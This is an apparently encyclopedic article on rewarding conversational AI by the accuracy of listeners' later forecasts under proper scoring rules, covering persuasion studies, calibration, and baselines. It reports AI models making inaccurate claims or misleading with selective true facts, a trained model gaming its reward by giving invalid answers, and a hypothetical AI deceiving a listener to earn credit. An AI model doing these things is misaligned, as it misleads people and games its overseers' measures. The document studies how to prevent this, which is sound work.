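# Scoring persuaded people's probability judgments with proper scoring rules

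## What it means to reward an AI by its listeners' forecasts

Scoring persuaded people's probability judgments is a method for training or evaluating AI systems that talk to people. After talking with the system, people state how probable they think certain events are. Once the outcomes are known, the developer scores the accuracy of those probabilities with a formula called a proper scoring rule and uses the score as the AI's reward or grade. The obvious alternative is to reward the AI for how far it shifts people's judgments, regardless of what actually happens.

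For example, a woman might think there is a 50% chance that her country's central bank will cut its interest rate at the next meeting, then raise her estimate to 80% after talking to an AI about inflation figures and the bank's recent statements. The conversation will have made her forecast more accurate if the bank cuts the rate, and less accurate if it doesn't. But even a cut wouldn't show that 80% was the right probability, because 95% would have been closer to the outcome.

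The woman is the *listener*, the person who talks to the AI or reads its text. Her 50% and 80% are *credences*, the probabilities a person gives to a statement, usually written from 0 to 1. A credence about a future event is a *forecast*. The question about the bank is a *resolving question*, one with a fixed date and fixed criteria for determining its answer.

There are two common ways to score her. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. At 0.8 she scores 0.04 if the bank cuts and 0.64 if it doesn't; if she had stayed at 0.5, she would have scored 0.25 either way. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. At 0.8 she scores −0.22 if the bank cuts and −1.61 if it doesn't. Whether higher or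 lower is better is a matter of convention. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat every score as a reward to maximize, while according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature treats scores as losses. The *listener score* is the score of her probability after the conversation, and the AI gets the credit or blame for it.

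The *calibration* of a set of forecasts is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. *Discrimination* is how well the probabilities distinguish events that happen from events that don't. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

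### Why overselling costs the AI

Suppose the true chance of a rate cut, given the evidence available at the time, is *p*, and the listener says *f*. With probability *p* the cut happens and her Brier score is (1 − *f*)². With probability 1 − *p* it doesn't, and her score is *f*². Her expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p* − 2*pf* + *f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term on the right, *p*(1 − *p*), doesn't contain *f*. It comes from the event's uncertainty, and nothing the AI tells the listener can reduce it. The second term is the squared distance between her credence and the true chance, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if its expected value is best only when the stated probability equals the true one. The log score is also strictly proper.

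Here is what that does to an AI's incentives when the true chance is 0.8 and the listener starts at 0.5:

| Listener ends at | Reward for belief change | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.1825 | −0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.1825 | −0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | minus infinity |

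If an AI believes the probability is 0.8 and leaves the listener at 0.8, it can expect a Brier penalty of 0.16. If it pushes her to 0.95, the expected penalty rises to 0.1825, the same as if it had left her at 0.65. A reward for belief change, by contrast, keeps growing until the listener is certain.

This holds on average, but on any single question the overselling AI may well come out ahead. The cut happens four times in five, and when it does, a listener at 0.95 scores 0.0025 against 0.04 for a listener at 0.8. On the fifth occasion she scores 0.9025 against 0.64, which more than cancels her advantage from the other four. The average gap of 0.0225 is small compared with its standard deviation of 0.12 per question. An evaluator comparing two such AIs would need about 114 independent questions before the gap was twice its standard error.

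The AI doesn't know *p* either, so it expects to score best by bringing the listener to its own estimate. If it believes 0.9 when the truth is 0.8, fully persuading the listener makes its expected score 0.01 worse than if the listener had believed 0.8. The listener score therefore rewards the AI both for having an accurate estimate and for getting the listener to adopt it.

That second part separates the scheme from the usual one. In the standard theory, the forecaster who states the probability also receives the score, and most machine-learning uses keep it that way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for instance, applies proper scoring rules to the confidence that a language model states in its own answers. With a listener score, the listener states the probability and the AI receives the score. The incentive argument still holds as long as the listener reports what she really thinks and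 the AI doesn't help choose the question or cause the outcome, but none of these conditions is guaranteed.

### What rewarding belief change does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion so far, gives a fair idea of what happens without any such check. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average condition shifted opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers also used a model with web search, which they had checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims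 that the AIs made.

Overall, 81% of the claims were judged accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. The most persuasive of eight prompting strategies was to tell the model to pack its case with facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than a plain "be as persuasive as you can". Under that prompt, the share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o dropped to 62%, from 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, it dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they had tried would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 22 checkable claims per conversation. Of those claims, 29.7% would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across conditions.

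One of their methods comes close to literally rewarding belief change. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the person's opinion, then had the AI draft at least twelve replies at every turn and send the one with the highest predicted shift. On open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The loss in accuracy is modest, but the method only picked among replies that an existing model had written. Training the conversational model directly on belief change would give it much more room to drift from accuracy.

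The researchers' evidence fits better with inaccuracy being a by-product than with lies being persuasive in themselves. When they told one model outright to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. A model pushed to produce many relevant facts may run out of accurate ones and continue with inaccurate ones. A reward for movement doesn't prevent this, since a false claim and a true one receive the same reward if they move the listener equally.

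Participants in these experiments reported how much they agreed with political opinions, such as that a government ought to raise taxes. No event will ever settle whether such an opinion is right, so their answers can't be scored against an outcome.

The conspiracy experiments measured something closer to a credence. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their confidence that it was true from 0% to 100%. The analysis included only people whose ratings were between 25% and 75%. GPT-4o then argued either for the theory or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.7 points when instructed to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when instructed to argue against it, and the difference in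 size was not statistically significant. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Judged by belief change alone, the AI that misled people and the AI that corrected them therefore performed equally well. However, participants found the misleading AI's arguments stronger and more informative, and came away trusting AI more.

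In a third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was about as effective as before when arguing against the theories, at 11.2 points, but its effect fell to 4.8 points when it argued for them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to make its assigned case and sometimes argued the other side.

The 4.8 points that remained are perhaps the most useful number in the paper. Fact-checks gave the claims on both sides nearly the same accuracy, 90 out of 100 for the theories and 91 against. The model was misleading people with true statements, selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A developer who graded the AI claim by claim would hardly see a difference between the two. The listener score does separate them. Take a listener who starts at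 0.55 on a theory that is in fact false, for a Brier score of 0.30. Moved by those averages, she ends at 0.36 after the first conversation and at 0.19 after the second. (This assumes that something does eventually settle the matter, which for many conspiracy theories is a lot to ask.)

It is less clear how much this matters outside a survey. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the result in its title, as does *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment. Both findings can be true, since holding someone's attention in a paid conversation is different from reaching them in daily life. The objection to rewarding belief change doesn't depend on how persuasive AI is, because even a weak persuader rewarded for shifting forecasts has no reason to stop at the right probability.

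### Weather, geometry and the aims of argument

The worry that forecasters will play to the grading scheme predates AI. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described it at the U.S. Weather Bureau, where a forecaster who knew how the bureau would grade forecasts might find it easier to work out what would score well than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", and proposed the squared-gap score for forecasts stated as probabilities.

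Brier's worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. These scores are twice what the formula above gives because Brier added the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain". Halved, the last two are 0.21 and 0.22. The first is the irreducible part, 0.3 × 0.7, and the second adds 0.1² for being off by a tenth.

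Brier also compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened. When the professional forecasters gave a probability between 80% and 100%, it rained only half the time, so those forecasts were poorly calibrated, overstating the chance of rain. Brier didn't think good calibration was enough. He thought the most useful forecasts were generally those near 0 or 1, provided the forecaster had the skill to justify them.

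Mathematicians then worked out which scores make honest forecasts the best strategy. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, and Gneiting and Raftery credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. The central theorem comes from McCarthy and from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1971 paper gave it the form that Gneiting and Raftery later made rigorous. For a yes-or-no event, the theorem starts with any strictly convex curve *G* over the interval from 0 to 1, meaning one that bends upward everywhere, with slope *G*′. A forecaster who says *f* scores *G*(*f*) + (1 − *f*)*G*′(*f*) if the event happens and *G*(*f*) − *f* *G*′(*f*) if it doesn't. Every such scoring rule is strictly proper, and apart from some technical conditions there are no others.

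Weighted by the true chance *p*, the two payments give an expected payment of *G*(*f*) + (*p* − *f*)*G*′(*f*), which is the height at *p* of the line tangent to the curve at *f*. A tangent to an upward-bending curve lies below the curve everywhere except at the point of contact, so the expected payment reaches *G*(*p*) only when the forecast *f* equals *p*. With *G*(*f*) = *f*² − *f*, the payments are −(1 − *f*)² and −*f*², the Brier score with its sign flipped, and the shortfall for saying *f* instead of *p* is (*f* − *p*)², the second term of the formula. Other curves penalize the same exaggeration differently, so a developer has to choose which curve to use.

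None of this theory concerns persuasion. The idea of judging a speaker by the effect on the audience's beliefs comes from philosophy, particularly from Alvin Goldman. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (1999) argued that we should evaluate social practices, including speech, by whether they increase people's possession of truth. Goldman did not accept agreement as a substitute, since people can agree on something false, such as that the earth is flat. Goldman's measure uses degrees of belief, so a rise in someone's belief in a statement from 0.40 to 0.80 is a gain if the statement is true and a loss if it is false.

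Goldman's measure is a sensible way to compare practices, but it would fail as a reward for an AI because it is linear. Suppose the AI gets *f* points when the statement is true and 1 − *f* when it is false, where *f* is the probability the listener assigns to the statement. If the true chance is 0.8, leaving the listener at 0.8 earns the AI 0.68 points on average, pushing her to 0.95 earns 0.77, and pushing her to certainty earns 0.80. An AI rewarded this way would therefore do best by making every listener certain of anything more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery likewise note that the linear score for continuous quantities is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Goldman was not designing an incentive, and the problem is easily fixed by keeping his aim but replacing the linear measure with a strictly proper one.

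It is harder to say whether accuracy is the right aim. In *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, Goldman (2003) later focused on *justified* belief instead. On this account, a good argument is roughly one suited to giving people justified belief in its conclusion through justified belief in its premises, though Goldman added that the same argument may justify one hearer and not another who has reason to distrust the speaker. The two standards usually agree, because justified beliefs are more likely to be true, but when they differ, the listener score tracks accuracy. An AI that says "80%, trust me" to someone who does trust it earns the same score as one that walks her through the evidence. Anyone who values the reasoning in itself has to measure it separately. Siegel (2023) holds that people can legitimately evaluate arguments along several dimensions while epistemic norms keep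 conceptual priority, which would allow for such a separate measure.

The application to AI is recent. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators test whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after talking to an AI about related topics. If they get systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them, even if nobody can identify a false statement. Finnveden also proposes tracking "asymmetric persuasion", or how good an AI is at persuading people of true things compared with how good it is at persuading them of anything. But general persuasiveness is easier to measure than the ability to persuade people of true things, so ordinary development will tend to improve general persuasiveness.

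Forecasting questions are one way around the obstacle, because their answers eventually become known. Finnveden would have AI systems write and resolve such questions in bulk, and would use those that resolve within one to twelve months to study which kinds of conversation lead people to accurate forecasts. In some trials, a team would make the AI as subtly misleading as possible to see whether people notice. Questions that take longer than a year to resolve provide almost no training data. The hope is that lessons from the shorter ones will carry over to them, but nobody can check this yet. Parts of this programme now exist. Some researchers have trained a model on its readers' forecasts, an approach called linguistic calibration, and others have run trials of AI assistants for human forecasters.

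### The procedure

1. The developer writes a resolving question and fixes the date and the source that will settle it.
2. The listener states a credence before the conversation, or a comparable person who never talks to the AI states one instead.
3. The listener talks to the AI or reads its text.
4. The listener states a credence again.
5. When the answer is known, the developer applies a strictly proper scoring rule to the credence from step 4, and may compare it with the score of the credence from step 2.
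6. The developer averages the scores over many listeners and questions, and uses them to train the AI or to evaluate it.

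## Choosing the scoring rule and the baseline

For step 5 of the procedure, the developer must choose a scoring rule and decide whether to credit the AI with the listener's final score or only with any improvement over the score she would have received without the AI. Rewarding the AI only for its listeners' calibration might seem simpler.

### Calibration without information

Suppose half the questions concern events with a 90% chance and half concern events with a 10% chance, and the AI knows which are which. If it tells every listener 50%, half the events happen, so the listeners are perfectly calibrated. But they have learned nothing about which events are likely, and their Brier score is 0.25 on every question. If the AI tells them what it knows, their probabilities become 90% and 10%. They are just as well calibrated, so a reward for calibration would be the same in both cases, but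 their expected Brier score falls to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

With a finite number of questions, scoring calibration alone can even reward the uninformative AI more. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often the events happened. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each chance exactly never states the same number twice, so every group contains a single event, with a frequency of 0 or 1, and the measured error is at least 1/3. If a forecaster always says 50%, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

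Sorting the forecasts into wider bins doesn't fix this. Hartline and colleagues prove that under all the calibration measures then known, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) points out that a forecaster can also choose forecasts to offset earlier errors. If fewer than 70% of the events that listeners called 70% likely have happened, an AI could improve its record by leaving the next listener at 70% on something it considers almost certain.

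Hartline and colleagues built a measure that removes the incentive to lie, because honest forecasts minimize its expected value. It splits the forecasts in two at a random threshold, sums the forecasts minus the outcomes on each side, adds the squares of the two sums, divides by the square of the number of questions, and averages the result over all thresholds. But it rewards informing people only weakly. If each of *T* questions is equally likely to have a true probability of 90% or 10%, the measure's expected value is 0.25/*T* when everyone forecasts 50% and 0.09/*T* when everyone is informed. With 1,000 questions the difference is 0.00016, while the expected Brier scores still differ by 0.16.

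### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score already includes calibration as one of its parts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed this in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the *N* forecasts by stated probability. In group *k*, *n*ₖ listeners say *f*ₖ and the event happens in a fraction *o*ₖ of cases. Over all the questions, it happens in a fraction *ō*, the base rate. Then

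average Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which carries a minus sign because it improves the score. The last term depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every AI tested on the same questions. Here is the split for the example above, with some other things that listeners might come to believe about the likely and the unlikely events:

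| Listeners' credences (likely, unlikely events) | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Listeners at 0.6 and 0.4 are badly calibrated, but they still score better than the perfectly calibrated listeners at 0.5. In the bottom row, the AI gets everything backwards, yet its listeners get the full discrimination score because the term measures only how far apart the groups are, regardless of direction. Discrimination alone would therefore be as bad a reward as calibration alone.

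Forecasters sometimes treat calibration as the lesser problem because it is fixable. Zhu and Ebert, in training material on weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but can't improve discrimination. A weather office that finds its 90% forecasts coming true 70% of the time can publish 70% instead. Such correction helps less when the forecast is a person's belief, because the developer can correct the numbers in the database but the listener still believes 90%.

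*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score, not only the Brier score, splits in this way. In practice, when listeners can type any number, many of the groups have only one or two members, which makes the calibration error look too large. If the developer merges these groups into bins, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the score.

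### Brier or log

The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, so in theory either will do. They differ most when a listener is nearly certain and wrong:

| Listener's probability for an event that happens | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier score can't get worse than 1, so it hardly distinguishes a listener at 1% from one at 0.1%. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance and the AI leaves a listener at 1%, ten times too high. This error adds 0.009², or 0.000081, to her expected Brier score, the same as leaving her at 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. The log score penalizes the first error about 40 times as much as the second, which is a good reason to use it for questions about rare disasters.

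A person who feels sure may well type 0%. If the event then happens, the AI's log score for that conversation is minus infinity, and so is its average over any number of conversations that include it. Developers therefore cap the penalty, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *AlphaBet*, a study that trained a language model to forecast events, that one obvious cap makes the score improper. Suppose the developer counts any probability below 0.001 for what happened as 0.001, and the event has a 0.05% chance. If it happens, a listener who reports 0% and a listener who reports 0.05% get the same capped penalty. If it doesn't, the first gets a perfect score and the second gets a small penalty. Reporting 0% therefore gives a better expected score than reporting the true chance, and this holds for any event with a chance below about 0.27%.

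It is safer to limit the listener's probability itself to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it. A listener at 0 then counts as 0.001 whichever outcome occurs, and the AI is neither rewarded nor penalized for moving a listener from 99.9% to 100%.

An unlimited penalty can also outweigh any other reward the developer adds. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports a toy experiment in which a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, then guessed the next draw and stated its confidence. It could also give a deliberately invalid answer with 0% confidence. The reward was one point for a correct guess plus the score of the stated confidence. The version trained with the Brier score guessed right 34.4% of the time and was well calibrated. The version trained with the log score gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy and calibration error were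 both zero.

Its behaviour was rational. Under the log score, an honest guess scores better on average than deliberate failure only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. Under the Brier score, an honest guess with chance *p* scores *p*² on average, which is never worse than the zero for failing. When the developer sets the question, the AI cannot choose to fail in this way. But a bounded listener score is still easier to balance with other rewards, such as a bonus for helpfulness.

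### Ways to spoil a proper score

Multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a constant to it preserves the incentive, but many other adjustments change it. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a "Brier Index", which converts the square root of the average Brier score into a percentage, with 50% for someone who always says 50%. They first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, and corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the square root of the Brier score is the distance between forecast and outcome, so it rewards pushing listeners to certainty, as Goldman's linear measure does. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already close to honesty. The index is therefore suitable for presenting an average over hundreds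 of questions, but not for rewarding one conversation.

The training software also adjusts scores, though less visibly. GRPO, a common training method, has the model produce several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its standard version also divides each score's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation, to put all questions on the same scale. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average preserves the incentive of a proper score, but dividing by the standard deviation generally changes the probability that training pushes the model toward.

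In an example with listeners, the true chance is 0.8, and half the sampled conversations leave the listener at 0.7 and half at 0.9. If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If it doesn't, they are 0.49 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the training signal four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. With many conversations per question, training then behaves as if the odds were 0.8/0.04 to 0.2/0.16, or 16 to 1, and pulls the AI towards 94% instead of 80%.

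Ye and colleagues observed this effect when they trained the model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score. The division steadily worsened the forecasts on both measures and made them too extreme. The share of questions on which the outcome the model rated most likely was correct barely changed, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the problem.

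### One model, five rules

All strictly proper rules have the same best answer, but the choice of rule could still affect training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this by training OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times, changing only the rule. All five runs used the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, the same optimizer and settings, 200 training steps and eight responses per question. The researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They then tested each version on 965 new questions, taking five forecasts per question.

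Besides Brier and log, they used the spherical score and two rules from the "beta" family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*f*² + (1 − *f*)²). The beta rules let the designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, with a peak near 12%, and Beta(8,8) puts it around 50%.

| Training rule | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
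|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

AUC measures discrimination, the chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that didn't. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and AUC, and the log-trained model had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. All five trained models had statistically significantly better Brier scores than the untrained model. The events happened 28.5% of the time, so forecasting 28.5% for every event would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

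The Brier rule beat the log rule on Brier score by only 0.0005, which is too little to mean much. When the researchers trained each of these two versions three times from different random seeds, the log rule came out slightly ahead, with an average Brier score of 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models alone ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. Average AUC was identical. The log rule was still better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, though its worst run (0.063) had a larger error than the best Brier run (0.059).

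The differences were clearer when errors were separated by kind. The researchers used a statistical model that divides an improvement in Brier score into three sources. *Bias* is a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. *Information* is the part of the variation in forecasts that relates to what happens. *Noise* is the rest of the variation, as when the same model says 60% on one try and 75% on the next. Each figure below is one source's contribution to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative figure means the model got worse in that respect.

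| Training rule | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

Most of the gain under every rule came from removing bias. The Brier-trained model also drew more information from the evidence, while the log-trained model's forecasts were less noisy, and the three-seed rerun showed the same difference. Turtel and colleagues suggest that noise matters less when someone can average many forecasts, and more when people act on a single one. A listener usually has one conversation and acts on one forecast, which would favour the log rule.

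That is weak evidence for choosing a rule, however. The experiment covers one base model and one set of questions, and three of the rules had only a single run. Response lengths also ranged from about 360 tokens under the spherical rule to about 2,700 under Beta(8,8), so the models didn't use equal computing power. Most importantly, the experiment scored the models' own stated probabilities, while a listener score also reflects a person's misunderstandings and rounding. Given how people answer, the Brier score seems the safer default for a reward, because no single listener can dominate the average. The log score, with the probabilities limited as above, is a useful second measure, and the better main one when rare events matter most.

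### What the AI should get credit for

Whichever scoring rule the developer picks, the final score alone is a poor measure of how much an AI helped. Suppose a listener gives 97% to something with a 99% chance, and the AI doesn't change her estimate. Her expected Brier score is 0.0103. Another listener gives 90% to something with a 50% chance, and the AI talks her down to 55%. Her expected score is 0.2525, about 25 times worse, even though her AI corrected a serious error and the first listener's AI changed nothing.

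The obvious remedy is an *improvement score*: the score of her credence before the conversation minus the score of her credence afterwards. Call the earlier credence *a*, the later one *b* and the true chance *p*. From the formula in the previous section, her expected Brier score was *p*(1 − *p*) + (*a* − *p*)² before and is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*b* − *p*)² after. Subtracting gives

expected improvement = (*a* − *p*)² − (*b* − *p*)²

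The term *p*(1 − *p*), which made the coin toss look like a failure, has cancelled, leaving only the reduction in her squared distance from the truth. The first AI now gets 0 and the second gets 0.4² − 0.05² = 0.1575. The uncertainty of the event also cancels with the log score.

The formula also penalizes overshooting. If the truth is 0.8 and the listener starts at 0.7, the AI scores 0.01 for bringing her to 0.8. It scores zero for bringing her to 0.9, because she is then as far above the truth as she was below it, and its score is negative if she ends up above 0.9.

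On any single question, the improvement score gives the AI the same incentive as the final score, because the earlier credence is a constant that the AI can't change. (If the AI can influence the earlier credence, it may raise its score by making that credence less accurate.) The improvement score helps in comparing results across questions and people, but an AI can score higher when its listeners start out badly informed, so ranking two AIs still requires the same questions and similar listeners.

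### Paying for each step

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) uses the same subtraction to combine several people's forecasts. An ordinary scoring rule pays each person for a separate forecast, so somebody has to merge them. Under Hanson's *market scoring rule*, there is always one current forecast, which anybody may change. When the outcome is known, each contributor receives the score of the forecast they left minus the score of the forecast they found, where a higher score is better. A contributor who made the forecast worse owes money, and has to put down a deposit beforehand to cover this.

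The rule gives contributors a reason to be honest. They can't change the forecast they found, so they can maximize the difference between the two scores only by maximizing the score of the forecast they leave. Under a proper rule, reporting what they believe gives that forecast its highest expected score. Anyone who disagrees with the current forecast can therefore expect to raise the score by replacing it with their own.

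Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, adds up the payments over many steps. Each forecast's score is added once, for the person who made it, and subtracted once, for the person who replaced it, so everything cancels except the last score and the initial one. The sponsor therefore pays no more for a hundred contributions than for a single one that makes the same overall change to the forecast.

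The turns of a conversation work the same way if the developer asks for the listener's credence after each. Suppose the true chance is 0.8, she starts at 0.5, and three replies from the AI take her to 0.7, 0.9 and back to 0.8. These are the improvements in her Brier score:

| Turn | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | +0.16 | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | +0.08 | −0.32 | 0 |
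| 0.9 to 0.8 | −0.03 | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Total | +0.21 | −0.39 | +0.09 |

A single reply that took her straight from 0.5 to 0.8 would earn the same totals. The AI can't raise its total by prolonging the conversation or by leading her away from the truth and back again, provided the developer penalizes it for the bad turns. If the developer counted only the gains, an AI could repeatedly talk a listener down from 0.8 to 0.5 without penalty and earn 0.09 each time it brought her back. Scoring each turn also records which replies helped. Here, the middle reply added nothing on average, even though it would have looked good in the four cases out of five when the event happened.

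When several speakers share the credit, one of them can gain by misleading the listener and correcting her later. Suppose two AIs talk to the same listener, who starts at 0.5 when the true probability is 0.8. One AI deliberately moves her down to 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.27. The other takes this as evidence and moves her down to 0.1, which loses it 0.13. The deceiver then moves her up to 0.8 and gains 0.49. Its total is 0.22, where honesty from the start would have gained 0.09, and the extra 0.13 is exactly what the other AI lost. Hanson's argument for honesty doesn't rule this out, because it only covers a speaker who makes one change and leaves.

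### What a control group adds

With an improvement score, the AI gets credit for any change in a person's accuracy between the two questions, whatever caused it. For example, if the true chance of a rate cut is 0.8, a speech by the central bank's governor might move people's estimates from 0.5 to 0.7. An AI that discussed only an unrelated topic with them would then show an expected improvement of 0.08.

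This is most serious on questions where news keeps arriving. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, asked 891 people to forecast 18 events over a week. They classed half of the events as "dynamic" in this sense, including whether the price of Bitcoin would go above $6,500 on a given day. A listener may also improve because the first question made her think about the matter, or because she looked it up.

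A control group of comparable people who never talk to the AI accounts for all of this. The developer assigns people at random, questions both groups at the same times, and credits the AI with the difference between their final scores. If a typical member of the control group ends at *c*, the expected credit is (*c* − *p*)² − (*b* − *p*)². This is the same formula as before, except that the listener's starting belief is replaced by what she would have believed without the AI.

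The two methods can disagree about whether the AI helped. Suppose the true probability is 0.8, a listener goes from 0.5 to 0.6 while talking to the AI, and a control group that spends the same time reading the news ends at 0.75. The before-and-after comparison gives the AI a credit of 0.05. The comparison with the control group gives it −0.0375, because the listener would have learned more by reading the news.

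The baseline should average the control group's scores, not their credences. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, half the control group is at 0.5 and half at 0.9, and the AI brings all its listeners to 0.7. The average credence is 0.7 in both groups, so a study of belief change would find no effect. But everyone in the control group is 0.2 from the true probability, so the AI has improved the expected Brier score by 0.04.

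The developer also has to decide what the control group does instead of talking to the AI. Siegert argues that a forecast should be compared with the one people would use if it weren't available, and that a weak reference exaggerates its added value. In his example, the average error score was 0.138 kelvin for a seasonal forecast of European summer temperatures, 0.22 for a forecast based only on the long-run average, and 0.18 for one that also took account of the previous summer. The seasonal forecast's advantage was therefore about 0.08 over the first reference and 0.04 over the second.

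*AlphaBet* contains a similar lesson, and its comparison is closer to the listener score because it scores articles by the forecasts readers make from them. Ye and colleagues gave other models the news articles that their trained forecaster had found, and compared the resulting forecasts with those the same models made from the untrained forecaster's articles or from the question alone. With the untrained GLM-4.5-Air as the reader, the Brier score (summed over all the possible answers, so on a larger scale than here) was 0.801 with no articles, 0.702 with the untrained forecaster's articles and 0.686 with the trained one's. The trained forecaster's articles lowered the score by 0.115 compared with no articles, which shows how much the reading helped, but by only 0.016 compared with the untrained forecaster's articles, which shows how much the training helped.

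Without a new AI assistant, most people with a question would use a search engine or an older chatbot, so a control group with access to those gives a fairer estimate of what the assistant contributes than a control group with no help. A developer can build this comparison into training by subtracting the control group's average score on a question from each listener's score on it. The AI has no contact with the control group, so it can't lower its scores. However, the developer has to pay for forecasts on every question from people the AI never helps.

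## Choosing questions whose answers will be known

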